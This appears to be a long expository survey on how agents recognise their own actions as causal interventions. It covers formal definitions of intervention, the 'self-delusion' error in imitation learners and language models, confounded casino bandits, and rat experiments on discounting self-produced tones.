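Sofia is certain that A causes B and suggests that Omar test this by setting B to 5. If Sofia is right, A will keep its usual mean of 0 and variance of 1, because intervening on an effect doesn't change its cause. Omar does something, and B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 7. Sofia points out that B was supposed to be exactly 5. Omar tries something else, and now B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia says that Omar intervened on A as well. On the next try, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution. Sofia says this proves that A causes B.

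Somebody who believed that B causes A could have been just as stubborn. On that view, the original data imply that A is on average half of B, with a variance of 0.5 around that value. Setting B to 5 should therefore give A a mean of 2.5. Here is how each of them could explain the same three results:

| What Omar observed | If A causes B | If B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| A has mean 2 and variance 4, B has mean 0 and variance 7 | Omar changed both | Omar changed both |
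| A is always 1, B is always 5 | Omar changed both | Omar changed both |
| A has mean 0 and variance 1, B is always 5 | Omar set B alone, as requested | Omar changed both, since setting B alone would have moved A |

The phrase "if you intervene on B" is ambiguous. If it means "if you do anything that makes B equal 5", Sofia's prediction is false even when A causes B, because Omar might disturb A at the same time. If it means "if you make B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A", the prediction is true by definition, whichever variable causes the other.

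Jørgensen and colleagues turn Sofia's habit into a formal rule. An action counts as a given intervention if and only if it gives the target variables the behaviour that the intervention specifies, leaves every other variable's dependence on its direct causes unchanged, and creates no dependence that the arrows rule out. They prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its result equals the model's prediction, even though the rule seems to translate the textbook definition faithfully. No experiment can then refute a causal model that fits the passive observations, and they call this interpretation circular.

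One might hope to find a better rule by listing what a sensible rule should do. Jørgensen and colleagues propose four conditions, on top of the basic one that the action must set its target correctly:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
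- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a particular intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependences the model's arrows rule out does not count as an intervention.

Each requirement seems reasonable, but together they recreate Sofia's problem. Suppose a rule meets all four, and under it an action that changes something counts as intervention d. By D4, the action's result is consistent with the model's arrows, so some intervention b in the model must reproduce that result exactly, if necessary by resetting every variable at once. Once b is added to the list under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for both. Since the predicted result for b matches what happened, so does the predicted result for d, which means the model's prediction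 for d could not have failed.

### Rules that allow a model to fail

Experiments can count as evidence against a model only if we drop at least one of the conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways to do this.

One option is to drop D1 and recognise only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes completely. They illustrate this with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified numbers, each unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone who measures only the total finds that the score rises by 0.5 per unit, and proposes that total cholesterol causes heart disease. An action that raises LDL by 1 and leaves HDL unchanged raises the total by 1 and the score by 2. Under this rule, the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. The model predicted that the score would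 rise by only 0.5, so it fails.

Under the circular rule, the same action would count as an intervention on both cholesterol and heart disease, so it would not refute the model. Only an action that kept the old relationship, such as raising LDL and HDL by half a unit each, would count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone.

Another option is to drop D2. An action then counts as an intervention on a variable if it sets that variable correctly and changes how that variable normally behaves, even if it also affects other variables. This rule suits a world in which every available action changes only one variable at a time, but it can fail badly elsewhere. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which one variable causes another and every action affects both, in proportions chosen to look like single interventions on a model with the arrow reversed. The rule then rejects the model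 with the correct arrow and accepts the reversed one.

Their left-right example is closer to an embodied agent's situation. A figure can go to any of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1 and the others give −1. When the figure picks positions at random, it wins two times in three on the left and one time in three on the right. An observer who records only the side and the reward proposes a model in which the side causes the reward. This model predicts that going left wins two times in three, but a figure that goes left by always choosing position 1 wins every time, so the model is wrong.

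Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention should count. In a study of smoking, for example, participants who also take up hard exercise to protect their hearts would not count, because that is not the simplest way to start smoking. This rule needs a measure of simplicity from outside the model, and whether the model is right depends on the measure. If the least specific action is the simplest, going left means picking among positions 1, 2 and 3 at random, and the model is right. If the shortest walk is the simplest, going left means going to position 2, which is two steps away, rather than 1 or 3, which are three. The figure then always loses, and the model is wrong again.

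The remaining two options are less useful. If D4 is dropped, experiments can count against a model only if it leaves some pair of variables without an arrow between them. Jørgensen and colleagues include a rule that drops D3 mainly to show that the other conditions don't imply D3.

### What this means for describing an agent

"The robot went left" and "the robot shook the branch" can each describe many different sequences of motor commands. Two observers could agree about every motor torque and how every leaf moved, but still disagree about whether the robot intervened on the branch. This can happen without either being mistaken about the robot, because they use different rules for what counts as an intervention.

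An observer can also end up in Sofia's position without noticing. Suppose a researcher believes that a robot gets fruit by intervening on branches. When a swing shakes the branch and no fruit falls, the researcher decides that the swing was too clumsy to count. When the stick misses the branch and hits the fruit directly, the researcher decides that the robot was intervening on the fruit instead. With these exceptions, no swing could count as evidence against the researcher's belief. The researcher can avoid this by deciding beforehand which movements count, such as every swing in which the stick touches the branch with at least a certain force.

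Another reason the success of a causal description is weak evidence about the agent is that an observer should expect to find one that fits. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if every action changes the distribution of the measured variables in some way, some causal model with suitable interventions will reproduce all the results. With more than one variable, several different models will.

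Human experimenters mostly manage because they share conventions about what counts as changing only one thing. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that these conventions hold when a language model proposes the experiments and a human carries them out. There is even less reason to expect them to hold between a human observer and a robot whose sensors may not distinguish branches from leaves.

The same result implies that an agent with its own causal model needs its own rule for connecting motor commands to the variables in that model. If the agent treats every surprise as a sign that it moved wrongly, it will never correct the model. The rule therefore has to be at least partly independent of the model's predictions. In some proposals, the agent learns surgical interventions as skills, which would give it such a rule.

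### The objection from identical behaviour

A sceptic might say that this leaves nothing for "awareness" to refer to. If two robots make the same movements and get the same fruit, an observer can describe both in the same way, and it is unclear what else could make only one of them aware of intervening. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" encourages this doubt, because on that view something is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to reach a goal.

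The usual reply is that two agents that have behaved alike so far may behave differently once conditions change. Suppose one robot uses the table of images and torques, and the other plans with the model F = S. Someone then clamps the branch in place. If the planning robot can recognise the clamp, it can work out that S will stay at 0 and that swinging is pointless. It might remove the clamp, although it has never had a reason to touch one before. The other robot will do whatever its table lists for the nearest image, which is probably to swing. An observer who assumed that both robots used the model would predict the wrong behaviour for one of them. Awareness in the sense used here therefore makes an observable difference, and researchers have designed behavioural tests around such changes in conditions.

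The reply draws support from Pearl's argument that the main role of causal models is to evaluate new actions and policies that nobody anticipated when building the model. In familiar situations, a stored habit may work just as well.

A sceptic could still describe a pair of robots that would behave identically under all possible conditions. No behavioural test could distinguish them, so the reply does not address this case. But such a pair is unlikely to exist in practice. If a scene has just 20 features that may each be present or absent, a table needs an entry for each of 2^20 situations, which is more than a million. A model needs only a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. Any real robot that handled all of those situations correctly would very likely contain something that worked like a model.

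An observer can also look inside a machine. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes an agent that maintains a weighted mixture of systems for different possible environments. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, except that it doesn't count its own past actions as evidence. The agent therefore treats its actions as interventions, and anyone who reads the update rule can see this. But the rule doesn't specify a target outside the body. It applies to every output in the same way, whether or not the output moves a branch.

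### A trained policy and the process that trained it

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may reduce the flow as well as a plumber could. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese if it goes to the correct side, whether by choice or by slipping:

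P(cheese | chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

P(cheese | chooses left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

If an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it should switch to the left, where its chance is now 0.7. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues represent p, q and the mouse's decision rule as extra "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables behave. An arrow from q to the decision rule means that the rule would change if q did.

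The method can also separate means from ends. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This resembles the requirement that an intervening agent intend both the shaking branch and the falling fruit.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the process of training a reinforcement-learning agent generally meets the criterion, but the trained policy generally does not. If an engineer reversed the robot's controls and trained it again, training would produce a different policy. If the controls were reversed only after training had ended, the policy would keep issuing the same commands in the same situations, because it is now fixed. They make the same distinction between the process of designing a thermostat and the installed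 thermostat, and conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

Even during training, the component that chooses actions may not be the one that responds directly to a change in what those actions do. In a common design, a component called the actor chooses the actions, while another called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version and find that the actor and the critic are separate agents. If actions start to affect the world differently, the critic's best estimates change. The actor's best choice changes only if those estimates do. After training, engineers usually need only the actor to run the robot.

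A policy with memory is harder to classify. Even if its network no longer changes, it may detect within a single trial that "left" now moves it right, and compensate. Kenton and colleagues' mouse adapts only between trials, and by that standard the policy still fails to adapt. But one could equally say that it has learned about the new controls and adapted to them.

This uncertainty comes from the criterion itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the mouse example with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent only in the version with them, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. Similarly, the planning robot has adapted to a new mechanism if the clamp counts as a change in how branches work, but it has followed its old policy in a new situation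 if the clamp is just one more thing its camera can see. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, even though their criterion was supposed to find a fact about the agent that did not depend on the observer.

Passing the test would not be enough for awareness either. Suppose a learner stores only two numbers, its average rewards after choosing left and after choosing right, and usually picks the side with the higher number. If it still tries both sides occasionally and gives more weight to recent rewards, it will switch sides when the cheese moves and when the ice gets worse. It adapts as Kenton and colleagues require, but it stores nothing about ice, position or cheese.

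## What an agent may infer from its own choice

What an agent concludes from its own choices is better evidence of whether it treats them as interventions than how well it adapts. Other people's choices are often good evidence about things you cannot see. If a colleague who has read the forecast takes an umbrella, it will probably rain, but your own choice to take one without having seen the forecast is no evidence of rain.

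### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O what they find (+1 for the prize, −1 for the frog). An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns a probabilistic model from many of the expert's games, but its data do not include Θ.

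As a spectator, the program does well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule tells the program where the prize is:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) × P(Θ = 1) / P(A = 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Now the program takes the expert's place and uses the same model to choose a box. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the program picks at random and gets box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, even though it will find a frog half the time. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

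The error comes from the term P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) = 1. This is true of the expert, who knew Θ, but the program's choice could not depend on Θ. The operation do(A = 1) replaces the expert's rule with a choice that has the same probability, q, wherever the prize is:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = q × 0.5 / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5

The q cancels, so the program's belief stays at one half, and so does its probability of finding the prize. Opening the box does provide evidence, which the program should use. Its belief after seeing the contents depends on how it treats its choice:

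Choice as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Choice as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for each possible θ and then divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which measures what a choice reveals about the chooser's knowledge. An agent should leave this factor out for its own choices, because it can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

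Suppose the program opens box 1 and finds the frog. The second formula gives 0.5 × 0 for box 1 and 0.5 × 1 for box 2, so the prize must be in box 2. The first formula gives 0 for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog. The deluded program has observed something that has probability zero under its model, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because that would mean dividing by zero.

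### How the error grows

Imperfect experts cause a subtler problem. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. One of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The program imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best.

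Suppose the program's first pull is arm 3, which pays nothing. Its initial belief that arm 3 is best was 0.2.

| Treatment of the pull | Weight for arm 3 | Weight for each other arm | New belief that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08 |

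The deluded program is more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. Pulling the arm multiplies the arm's odds relative to any other arm by 6, and losing divides them by 3, so each losing pull doubles the odds. This makes the program more likely to pull arm 3 again.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty pulls for each treatment, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the program treated its pulls as evidence, it found arm 1 in only one run. In another it settled on arm 2, and in the third it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although that arm paid out only five times. When the program treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of each run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the formulas predict this pattern.

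For sequences of any length, the rule is to choose the next action from

P(next action | do(all past actions), all past observations)

An agent can easily follow this rule by picking one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and then updating only on the result. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandits. Under broad conditions, the agent ends up behaving like the expert, even though no one tells it what the expert knew.

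### When the two treatments agree

If the boxes are transparent, it doesn't matter whether the program conditions on its choice or intervenes, because it can already see Θ and P(a | θ) adds no information. More generally, the two treatments agree when no hidden fact influenced both the expert's choices and what followed. They nearly agree when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical tasks.

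The direction of the causal arrows also matters. Suppose a host waits for the program to choose and then secretly puts the prize in that box. The choice now causes Θ, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1, and certainty is justified. Recordings of games would look the same in both versions, because the prize is always in the box that the player opens. What the program can infer from its choice therefore depends on whether the prize was placed before or after it chose, which the recordings don't show.

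### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network to treat its past actions as interventions without anyone having to calculate the formulas. Each training episode begins with a random Θ, which the expert sees and the network does not. An episode repeats these steps:

1. The network gives a probability to each action the expert might take, and picks its own action at random according to those probabilities.
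2. The expert reveals what it would have done in this situation. The network's penalty is −log of the probability that it gave to the expert's action.
3. The episode continues with the network's action, and the expert's answer plays no further part.
4. The network predicts the next observation, sees what really happens and receives a penalty of the same kind.

The penalty in step 4 is a factual signal about what happened, while the one in step 2 is a counterfactual signal about what the expert would have done.

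In the prize-or-frog problem, the untrained network opens boxes at random and finds frogs about half the time, so it learns to expect a prize with probability one half. In a second round with the same boxes, the expert always answers box 2 after a frog in box 1, so the network learns to switch. The method works because the network chooses without seeing Θ, so its own actions in the training data provide no evidence about Θ and there is no misleading correlation to learn.

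However, this requires an expert who can respond to the network's mistakes. Suppose there are only recordings, and the network picks box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with box 1 would also change Θ. Collecting more recordings doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021.

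If the network can try its actions in the real environment, it may not need the expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten are the same in every game, and those of the last five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need to correct a switch. A small network trained on their games learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the switches, even though it was guessing the last five.

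Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the network's predictions about the lock and the true probabilities, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they retrained the network on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. Retraining corrected what the network predicted from its choices but hardly improved its guesses at the code. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

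A network can also draw false conclusions about itself. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them spoil the sequence later. A network that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond with probability

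0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is a mistake, because after a first diamond the same network would always choose two more and win. It treats the first diamond as evidence of a careless player, even though the player is the network itself. If it is retrained repeatedly on its own winning games, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, approaching 1.

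### Self-delusion in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. People wrote much of its training text, and they often knew things that the text doesn't mention. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that there are only tacos, and soon brings up cheeseburgers again. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read it, but the assistant may have guessed and then taken its own sentence as evidence of what the menu contains.

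To avoid this, the model would have to treat a token it wrote as a different symbol from the same token written by a user. With two possible tokens, there are 2^3 = 8 histories of length three. Recording who wrote each token increases this to 4^3 = 64. Training would need to cover both versions of every token, since anyone might write any part of a conversation.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can only guess who wrote a research paper, outputs "Maxwell", and then builds on this answer as if it were established. They left tests on full-scale language models to future work. The later experiments described below found related errors, but none isolates self-delusion.

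The closest match is an experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 models a ten-armed bandit and a history of earlier pulls and rewards. They generated the history with a random policy and repeated its last action up to 100 times, so how often an arm appeared was no evidence of its quality. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it relied too much on whichever arm had the best rewards so far.

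Schmied and colleagues suspect that the small model's bias comes from supervised pre-training, because programs trained to imitate demonstrations have a similar "copycat" bias. That fits the self-delusion account, since a competent person's repeated choice is usually evidence that the choice is good. The models explored more after being fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on their own outputs, though still not optimally.

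A small model may repeat a failed action even after an explicit report of the failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each was given a record of a failed call to a software tool, such as one with a missing argument, followed by an error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

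Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and found that the presence of the call in the text alone accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. Self-delusion could explain this, because whoever wrote a call in the training data usually had reason to make it. But language models also tend to repeat any text in front of them, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not solve the problem, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

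Reasoning text can have a similar influence. In an experiment reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a grid and added a sentence saying that, on another look, its second-favourite move was correct. The agent had received no new observation. In the 201 cases analysed, the added sentence changed the agent's preferred move every time if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its original move, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Controls using neutral and supportive sentences indicated that the change was mainly due to the sentence's content.

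This is weaker evidence of self-delusion. The grid was not hidden, and the sentence was a false report of a second look at it. An agent also has good reason to trust its own reasoning, because working something out can reveal what was already implicit in its observations. Still, the agent could not reliably tell a real second look from a false report of one.

### Why standard reinforcement learning avoids the error

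A conventional bandit program that pulls arm 3 and loses lowers its estimate for arm 3. It does not treat its choice as evidence in the arm's favor. Ortega and colleagues explain that researchers in control and reinforcement learning leave the agent out of the probabilistic model. In P(s′ | s, a), the action a is an index that selects a distribution, although the notation makes it look like an observed random event. The model assigns no probability to a, so there is no factor P(a | θ) to include by mistake, and ordinary conditioning produces the formula for an intervention.

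Treating actions as indexes works because the agent usually generates its own data. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning researchers can choose how their agents explore and can run millions of trials in a simulator, while economists mostly study records of choices that correlate with unobserved causes. Treating actions as indexes doesn't protect an agent that learns from confounded records like these.

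The agent thus gets the right answer because its designer separated actions from observations. It does not have to represent its choice as an intervention, or represent the choice at all. Whether learning online is enough to make reinforcement learning causal is a separate dispute.

The protection also covers only the agent's direct outputs. When an agent presses a lever to sound the tone, the press is an index but the tone is part of the next state. An agent that doesn't remember the press may therefore avoid self-delusion about the press but make the same error about the tone.

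### Which events are the agent's own

Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, notes that decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence usually take for granted the choice of which events count as actions. He describes interventions as tags that mark events as the subject's own, and compares them to antibodies, which maintain the boundary between the body and foreign matter. Brains may mark their own actions in a similar way when they send a copy of each motor signal to the sensory system.

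Ortega then asks what criterion a subject uses to tag an event, whether it must learn this criterion, and whether it gains anything from the distinction. His example of a visitor from another planet suggests an answer to the last question. The visitor doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the barometer controls the weather, and considers both equally likely. In Ortega's invented numbers, sunshine and rain are equally common, as are low and high readings, and a low reading goes with sunshine three times out of four.

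Suppose the visitor sees a low reading and then rain. Under either hypothesis, this combination has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the visitor learns nothing about which causes which. Now suppose that the visitor sets the reading to low and then sees rain. If the weather controls the barometer, rain still has a probability of 0.5. If the barometer controls the weather, the probability of rain is 0.25. The visitor's belief that the weather is in control should therefore rise to

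0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 2/3

Both cases have the same reading and the same weather, but only in the second can the visitor learn something about the direction of the arrow. But the tag must be correct. If the visitor wrongly believed it had set a barometer that fell by itself, it would reach 2/3 without justification.

Learning the tags from experience is difficult. An event that the agent caused should be independent of whatever the agent could not know, but an event may be independent of those facts for other reasons, such as when somebody else sets the barometer at random. Ortega leaves the criterion for tagging as an open question. Tagging also changes the agent's model so that the action looks inevitable. Before setting the barometer, Ortega's visitor gave a low reading a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, its probability is 1 in the revised model, as if the visitor had intended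 it all along, and the original probabilities cannot be recovered from that model.

### When an inclination is evidence

The program with the boxes could ignore its own choice because the prize's location had not influenced that choice. In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl devised a hypothetical casino in which hidden facts influence what a gambler wants to do. Bareinboim and colleagues give an updated account of the example.

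A gambler arrives at one of two linked slot machines and can either stay there or switch to the other. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and half of the machines at which they arrive are blinking, independently of each other. Sober gamblers prefer quiet machines and drunk gamblers prefer blinking ones, but they don't realise that this is affecting their choice. The casino does. Its machines use cameras to tell who is drunk, and adjust the chance of winning:

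| Gambler | First machine | Inclination | Chance of winning by staying | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each row is equally likely, so the average chances of winning are:

Following the inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15

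Always staying: (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

Always switching: (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30

Going against the inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45

Choosing by a coin toss also gives a payout rate of 0.30, the minimum the law requires in this example. Inspectors who assign players to machines at random will measure exactly this rate, while ordinary gamblers win half as often. A standard bandit algorithm does no better than a coin toss, however long it plays, because staying and switching are equally good on average. An agent that notices its inclination and does the opposite wins three times as often as one that follows it.

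This is consistent with the rule for the boxes. A gambler who feels like staying must be in the first or last row of the table, with probability one half each. Deliberately switching does not change those probabilities, so the chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45. The gambler should treat the inclination as evidence and the final choice as an intervention. In Pearl's terms, the inclination is an act, whose causes the gambler can infer, and the final choice is an action, whose consequences are not yet settled.

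A gambler's choice fails Woodward's fourth condition for an intervention if the gambler simply follows the inclination, as does the lever press of the agent that presses only when it sees the light.

The question "I am about to stay, but would I win if I switched?" is counterfactual, because it combines what the gambler would naturally do with the result of doing something else. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an experiment that can answer it. They interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was about to do, pick its action at random, and record the result. After enough trials, the agent can choose the action with the best record for its current inclination. In simulations of the casino, an algorithm that kept separate estimates for each inclination learned to win more often than the standard version. The standard version is expected to fall short by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins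 per play, or about 150 wins after 1,000 plays.

With only two options, the agent could work out the answer by combining the ordinary gamblers' results with those of the inspectors. Half of all gamblers are inclined to switch, and they win 15 per cent of the time when they do. The inspectors' win rate for switching, 0.30, is an average over both inclinations. If z is the chance of winning by switching when inclined to stay, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z, so z = 0.45. With more options, these two kinds of data are not enough in general.

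Using the inclination never lowers the best achievable result, since the agent can ignore it. The inclination adds nothing if no hidden fact influences both it and the reward. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives conditions for telling from a causal graph when the best policy that uses the inclination is no better than the best policy without it. Skalnes also proves why the 2015 algorithm works and extends the results to sequences of actions.

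A practical objection is that the inclination may be unavailable. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) illustrates this with a medical example in which rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier anyway, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. A researcher may not know what each patient would have done without the prescription, but often knows whether the patient followed it. The paper proposes using this record of compliance as a partial substitute for the inclination.

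It can also be unclear which inclination counts. People change their minds while deliberating, and Bareinboim and colleagues use the last choice before the agent acts. But suppose a gambler has learned to do the opposite of what feels right, and does it so habitually that the opposite now feels right. Reversing this new inclination would bring back the original choice, and the chance of winning would fall to 0.15. The agent's estimates remain useful only while the same process produces its inclinations.

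For an artificial agent, the inclination is useful only if it contains information that the part making the final decision lacks. If a policy computes its preferred action from observations that the agent has already taken into account, knowing the preference adds no information. The inclination is more likely to help when it comes from a person or from a component with its own sensors.

Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a stock-control system that sees what a shop manager is about to order. The system earns an expected reward of 0.9 per step by doing the opposite of what the manager intends, and 0.1 by doing the same. The manager's intention reveals a hidden influence on the reward, and a fully autonomous system would lose this information. The researchers therefore also consider systems that ask for human input only part of the time, such as a self-driving car that may consult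 its driver for at most 10 per cent of the journey.

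## Behavioural signs of intervention awareness in animals and children

Animals cannot report what they infer from their own actions, so researchers have to infer it from their later behaviour. Torresan and Baltieri identify two signs of intervention awareness in this research. One is discounting, in which an animal that produces an effect itself does not treat that effect as evidence that its usual cause is present. The other is making a new intervention after only watching events.

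### Rats that sound their own tone

*Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known evidence of discounting. It concluded that rats can learn a causal model by watching and then predict what an intervention will do. The earlier example of the light, the tone and the food is a simplified version of this work. In the first experiment, rats had three kinds of trial, four of each per day, for six days. In the first kind, a ten-second light came just before a ten-second tone. In the second, the light came just before ten seconds of access to sugar water. In the third, a noise and the sugar water came together. For some rats, clicks replaced the light or the tone and the noise swapped roles.

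The tone and the sugar water never came in the same trial, so a rat that only counted how often sugar water had accompanied the tone would have got 0 out of 24. To expect sugar water on hearing the tone, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the light comes before the tone and that the light comes before sugar water.

The researchers then put a lever in each chamber and counted how often the rats poked their noses into the feeding niche. When one rat pressed its lever, the tone sounded in its own chamber and in that of a second rat, whose lever did nothing. Both rats heard the same tones, but only the first rat caused them. If rats regard the light as the common cause of tone and food, the rat that pressed should expect less food than the rat that only listened. The light had come on for only ten seconds at a time, in trials about five minutes apart, so a rat that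 had just pressed the lever had good reason to assume the light was off.

Blaisdell and colleagues analysed data from 23 rats. Rats that made the tone poked less than those that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, P < 0.05), while rats that made the noise poked about as much as those that only heard it. The causal account predicts both results, because a noise that brings food should still do so when the rat makes it. However, the evidence that the effect of making the sound differed between the tone and the noise was borderline (P = 0.05).

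In a second experiment with 40 rats, some learned the same common-cause arrangement, while others learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. For a rat that has learned the chain, the tone is a cause and not a side effect, so pressing the lever should not reduce its expectation of food.

While the tone was sounding, the results did not match the prediction. Rats that had pressed the lever nose-poked less, and the kind of training made no significant difference. The predicted pattern appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone had ended, when pressing reduced nose-poking among the common-cause rats but not among the chain rats. This is a sensible time to look for expectation in the chain rats, whose food would be due then, but a stranger choice for the common-cause rats. In their training, the tone and the food had each directly followed the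 light, so they should have expected food during the tone.

### Other reasons to poke less

A rat that presses a lever differs from one that listens in more ways than in what it can infer. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed that pressing the lever simply gets in the way of visiting the feeder. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, argue that pressing the lever belongs to a natural feeding sequence, in which a rat first noses around places where it has found food and then grabs and bites. These explanations agree with the causal one about the main result but differ elsewhere:

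| Situation | The rat reasons with a causal model | Pressing gets in the way | Pressing is part of a feeding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat makes the tone, common-cause training | fewer pokes | fewer pokes | fewer pokes |
| Rat makes the tone, chain training | no change | fewer pokes | probably fewer pokes |
| Rat makes the noise that came with food | no change | fewer pokes | probably fewer pokes |
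| The seconds before a press | no change | no change | more pokes, then a fall |
| A press that makes no sound | no change | fewer pokes | fewer pokes, after an earlier peak |

Blaisdell and colleagues had considered whether pressing the lever interfered with visiting the feeder. They pointed out that rats in the two tone conditions pressed about equally often, averaging 21 presses when the lever produced the tone and 19 when it did not. But session totals do not show what the rats did during the tone. Dwyer and colleagues repeated both experiments and recorded what the rats did during the critical sounds. In conditions where rats pressed the lever more then, they visited the feeder less.

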